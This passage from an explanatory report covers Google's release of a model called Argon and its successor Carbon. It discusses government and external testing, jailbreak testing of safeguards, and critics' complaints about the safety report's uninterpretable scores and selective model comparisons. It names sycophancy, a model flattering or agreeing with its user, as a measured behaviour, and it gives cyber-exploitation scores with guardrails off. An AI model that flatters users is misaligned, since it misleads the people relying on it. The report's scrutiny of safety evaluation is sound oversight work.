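Google had already restricted cyber access by reserving Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders, but with Argon it applied the restriction to its main model.

### Outside testing

The US government was the most prominent outside body that had a chance to examine Argon before its general release. Google said on 30 September that it was "actively engaged" in the voluntary process while it gradually expanded access. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google did not answer journalists' questions about the American institute, and UK AISI received the model only after its release.

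Google's statement shows only that the process was under way by the time the Fairwind partners got the model. It does not show whether the government had finished its tests, what it examined or whether it could have delayed the release. A voluntary process gives officials information and perhaps some influence, but Google still makes the release decision.

Google also reported independent external testing in the chapters on CBRN threats, cyberattacks and manipulation, so outside testers helped assess both areas in which Google could not rule out danger. In those areas, their work is most useful for checking whether Google underestimated the model.

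Once a developer accepts that a model may be at a CCL, it has a greater need for outsiders to try to break the safeguards. Google's safeguards chapter has no separate section on external testing, although outside specialists may have contributed to the jailbreak tests. The Fairwind partners can say a lot about how well Argon finds weaknesses, but they are not a good substitute for outside safeguard testers because they use the model without safeguards and so learn little about how well those safeguards work.

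### A long report that was hard to read

Mowshowitz welcomed the amount of material. He counted 217 pages in the report and 14 in the model card, compared with 25 in Gemini 3 Pro's framework report. He found most of the results unsurprising and did not think Argon was dangerous enough to justify a major alarm.

He was frustrated with how Google used the space, writing that it often concentrated on the wrong details and gave scores without any way to interpret them. He also called its table of capability thresholds sloppy and confusing. Google wrote in the model card that red-teaming results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which did not reassure him. Readers who don't know the thresholds learn from this only that Google decided to launch.

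Stein-Perlman made much the same complaint about AI companies in 2025, when Google's reports were far shorter, so making the reports longer has not solved the problem.

Mowshowitz also accused Google of comparing Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always came out ahead. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 80 on a safety test, the newer 3.8 Flash scores 90, and Argon scores 85. Argon looks like an improvement if Google shows only the comparison with 3.1 Pro.

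Each comparison has an innocent explanation, since 3.1 Pro was the previous large model and 3.8 Flash the most recent one. Showing both every time would have answered the objection and added only one column. Mowshowitz's clearest example was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, so this criticism weakens the findings on cyberattacks and biology less. Those findings depend on how close Argon is to a fixed level, and doing better than an older model would not make it safe.

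In the report, Google said it had expanded its reporting because models were advancing quickly and their risks called for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". That explanation supports Mowshowitz's praise for the report's length but doesn't help readers interpret the scores.

He also worried more broadly about assessments in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgement. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. The decisions of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have seemed reasonable to him so far, but he complains that none of them will commit to anything. Google's finding on Argon illustrates the difficulty. Google took more precautions than it had for any model with only an alert, but did not say which result led it to do so.

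### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google announced a successor within a month. On 28 October, in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called the new model Google's strongest and emphasised its cybersecurity skills. According to Help Net Security, Google again planned to start with a small group of cyber defenders, extend access through Fairwind and refine the safeguards before a wider release. The safeguards build on Argon's.

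With its guardrails off, Carbon scored 88.2 per cent on a test of finding weaknesses in real software and 54.8 per cent on a test of judging whether weaknesses can be exploited. The second skill is closer to what an attacker needs. On 23 November, almost four weeks after the announcement, Google DeepMind's index of model cards still had no entry for Carbon.
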